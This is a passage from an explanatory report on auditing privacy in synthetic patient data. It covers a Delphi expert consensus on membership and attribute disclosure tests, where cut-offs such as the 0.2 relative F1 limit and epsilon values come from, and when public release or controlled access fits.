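Pilgram and colleagues used a Delphi process to seek agreement on how data holders should measure privacy in synthetic tables. In this process, experts score statements anonymously, see the group's scores and then score again. The researchers looked for experts on the editorial board of a data privacy journal and the committee of a data privacy conference, and asked for further nominations. Thirteen of the 20 people they invited took part, and all 13 completed the three rounds in 2024. Experts from six regulators in Asia, Europe and North America commented on the background report but did not vote. The panel had no patient representatives or members of ethics committees because the study was about technical measurement.

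The panel of 13 experts scored 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A statement had consensus if the middle half of the scores spanned no more than one point, and the median decided whether the consensus was for or against. The panel reached agreement on ten statements, though two experts disagreed with one of them.

The researchers stopped when the scores no longer changed significantly between rounds. With only 13 people, a statistical test would detect only large changes, so the lack of significant change is weak evidence that opinions had settled.

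The panel agreed that data holders should:

- measure membership disclosure and attribute disclosure
- not report similarity scores, such as distance to the closest record, as evidence of privacy on their own
- not rely on epsilon unless it is close to zero, and run the same tests on differentially private data as on any other synthetic data
- test all records, not only those they expect to be vulnerable
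- report results both for the dataset they will release and across several datasets from the same generator
- base attacks on quasi-identifiers, the facts an attacker could plausibly know

A diagnosis column can be a quasi-identifier for some patients and not for others, because many people can see that a neighbour is obese, but few know that the neighbour has a rare kidney disease. Pilgram and colleagues advise trying every combination of quasi-identifiers and reporting the highest risk. In their simulation, even the highest F1 score fell sharply when the attack had to match on every column at once, as many published audits require.

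The panel's advice to test all records appears to conflict with *Achilles' Heels* and with the method in Singapore's guide that targets people with rare values. The panel recommends testing everyone because a data holder may guess wrongly about who is vulnerable, as auditors did when they looked at one column at a time. A hospital that cannot run a full attack on every patient could satisfy both by running a fast attack on everyone, then a full attack on the highest scorers and the most unusual records.

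### Membership disclosure in the framework

The panel recommends measuring membership disclosure only when the attacker would learn something new about people from the same population as the training data. The most common worry is that an attacker will pick targets from the general public and learn that they have a disease such as HIV. The recommendation excludes this case because the usual audit takes its non-members from other people with the disease.

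Pilgram and colleagues illustrate the difference with 1,000 training records drawn from 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa, a city with 322,835 young people in total. Suppose an attack labels members as members ten times as often as it does non-members. If the attacker picks targets from the 2,172, a positive guess is right about 90% of the time. If the attacker picks them from all young people in the city and the false positive rate stays the same, a positive guess is right about 3% of the time. That guess is less reliable but more damaging when correct, because it reveals that the person has HIV.

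The framework therefore has no ready-made metric for specialist clinics, where membership is most sensitive, and the researchers list this as a gap for future work. The recommendation is better read as calling for a different audit, with non-members drawn from the wider population the clinic's patients live in, though a clinic that took it literally might skip the audit altogether. The different audit would need records of people who do not attend the clinic, which another hospital or a health survey might supply.

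### Where the cut-offs come from

The panel agreed with every statement except one, which proposed a limit of 0.2 on the relative F1 score as a starting point for judging membership disclosure. This score is the corrected score M from the partitioning method, and El Emam and colleagues use the same limit for it. The panel's consensus on this statement was that it was uncertain. Some experts objected to any default because people would apply it without considering the context, and others saw too little evidence for 0.2 in particular.

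The 0.2 threshold is not based on harm to patients. Mosquera and Fang explain that earlier papers accepted up to a 20% increase in accuracy over a naive guess. Pilgram and colleagues also justify it by its use in earlier work. The PDPC's annex lists 0.2 as a typical value, but El Emam contributed that part of the annex and also led the consensus study with Pilgram, so its appearance in a regulator's guide is not independent support.

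The limit can also allow F1 to rise by much more than 20%. M is the fraction of the gap between the naive score and a perfect score that the attack closes, so a limit of 0.2 lets it close a fifth of the gap. For the clinic whose 10,000 patients are 5% of the local population, the naive F1 is 0.095 and the highest passing F1 is 0.276, nearly three times as high. The table shows how many of the 10,000 patients an attack could identify, with no false positives, before the synthetic data failed the test.

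| Share of the population in the training data | Naive F1 | Highest F1 that passes | Patients identified without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.208 | 1,160 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.276 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.467 | 3,040 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.733 | 5,790 |

The allowance grows as the training data cover more of the population. But the PDPC warns that a larger share makes it easier to work out who was included, as when a sample covers 90% of a population rather than 20%. A hospital that uses M should therefore also report how many people the attack identifies at a very low false positive rate.

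Other limits were set for different problems. The PDPC lists 0.09, the re-identification limit that European and Canadian medicines regulators use for anonymised clinical reports. This value falls within the range of examples in ISO/IEC 27559. El Emam's part of the annex applies 0.09 to synthetic data as a limit on the chance that an attacker learns something new from a synthetic record resembling a real person. The PDPC cautions that the calculation for synthetic data is very different from the one for anonymised records. The AUC limit of 0.55 in PEARL, the audit of student data, is that project's own rule.

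For differential privacy, the annex lists values of epsilon that organisations have published. Apple used 2 to 8 for data from its devices, and the 2020 US census used 17.14 for its file on individuals. These precedents do not show that the values are safe for patient records, since even an epsilon of 8 permits almost perfect membership inference in the worst case. Researchers also disagree widely about what counts as a small epsilon. Pilgram and colleagues cite papers that use 0.1 and others that accept anything below 10.

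The annex also describes a score with a built-in comparison group, contributed by Singapore's research agency A*STAR. The data holder attacks people in the training data and people held out of it, then calculates

R = (success rate on members − success rate on non-members) / (1 − success rate on non-members)

If the attack succeeds on 30% of members and 20% of non-members, R is 0.125. The agency gives no universal limit for R, but advises fixing one before generating the data. Otherwise, a hospital could see the result first and then choose a limit that its release passes.

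### Open release or controlled access

Pilgram and colleagues distinguish vulnerability from risk. Vulnerability is how likely an attack is to succeed, given the data, while risk also depends on how likely anyone is to try. An audit estimates vulnerability, and only for the attacks it includes, so two hospitals with identical audit results can reasonably make different release decisions.

Suppose a general hospital and an addiction clinic each train a generator on 10,000 patients. In both audits, the best attack finds 1% of members, about 100 people, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Each institution can either put the synthetic data online or let approved researchers analyse them in a secure environment, under a contract that forbids identifying anyone.

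| | Public download | Secure environment and contract |
|---|---|---|
| General hospital | Arguable, because membership reveals only that someone was a patient, but the hospital should first find out why 100 people stand out | Reasonable |
| Addiction clinic | Hard to defend, because an employer who already suspects an applicant could become almost certain | Defensible if researchers cannot bring in outside records |

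The secure environment helps because an attacker needs the target's real record to compare with the synthetic data. If researchers can't import files, they can't easily run the attack, though they might still recognise a patient they know. The contract adds a penalty for trying. Neither removes the trace of the 100 patients from the data, so the protection ends if someone copies the data out of the environment.

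The guidance supports treating public release and controlled access differently. The ICO accepts less stringent measures, such as adding less noise, in a secure research environment than for a release to the world. The PDPC advises organisations to put protection ahead of usefulness when they release data publicly, and to control access when the remaining risk is high or the data are very sensitive. It also recommends contracts that prohibit re-identification. US law has a similar arrangement for real records under HIPAA, where a hospital may share a "limited data set" that keeps dates and postcodes with researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

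Controlled access also makes it easier to respond to risks that grow after release. The PDPC expects the risk from any synthetic dataset to increase as computers and methods of linking data improve, and recommends regular reviews, especially of public releases. If a review finds a problem, a hospital can close a secure environment, but it cannot recall files people have already downloaded. The generator needs protection too, because an attacker who steals it may be able to reconstruct some of the training data.

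Controlled access gives up some of the benefit of synthetic data. A researcher who must sign a contract and work in a secure environment may wonder why the hospital does not provide the real records there. Synthetic data could still be quicker to obtain if the hospital has a lighter approval process for it. CPRD takes a middle course and licenses its synthetic datasets to researchers for a fee. Myles and her co-authors, who aimed in part to make such data available for research, conclude in *High-fidelity synthetic patient data applications and privacy considerations* that custodians can address privacy concerns by combining safeguards during generation with a re-identification assessment afterwards.
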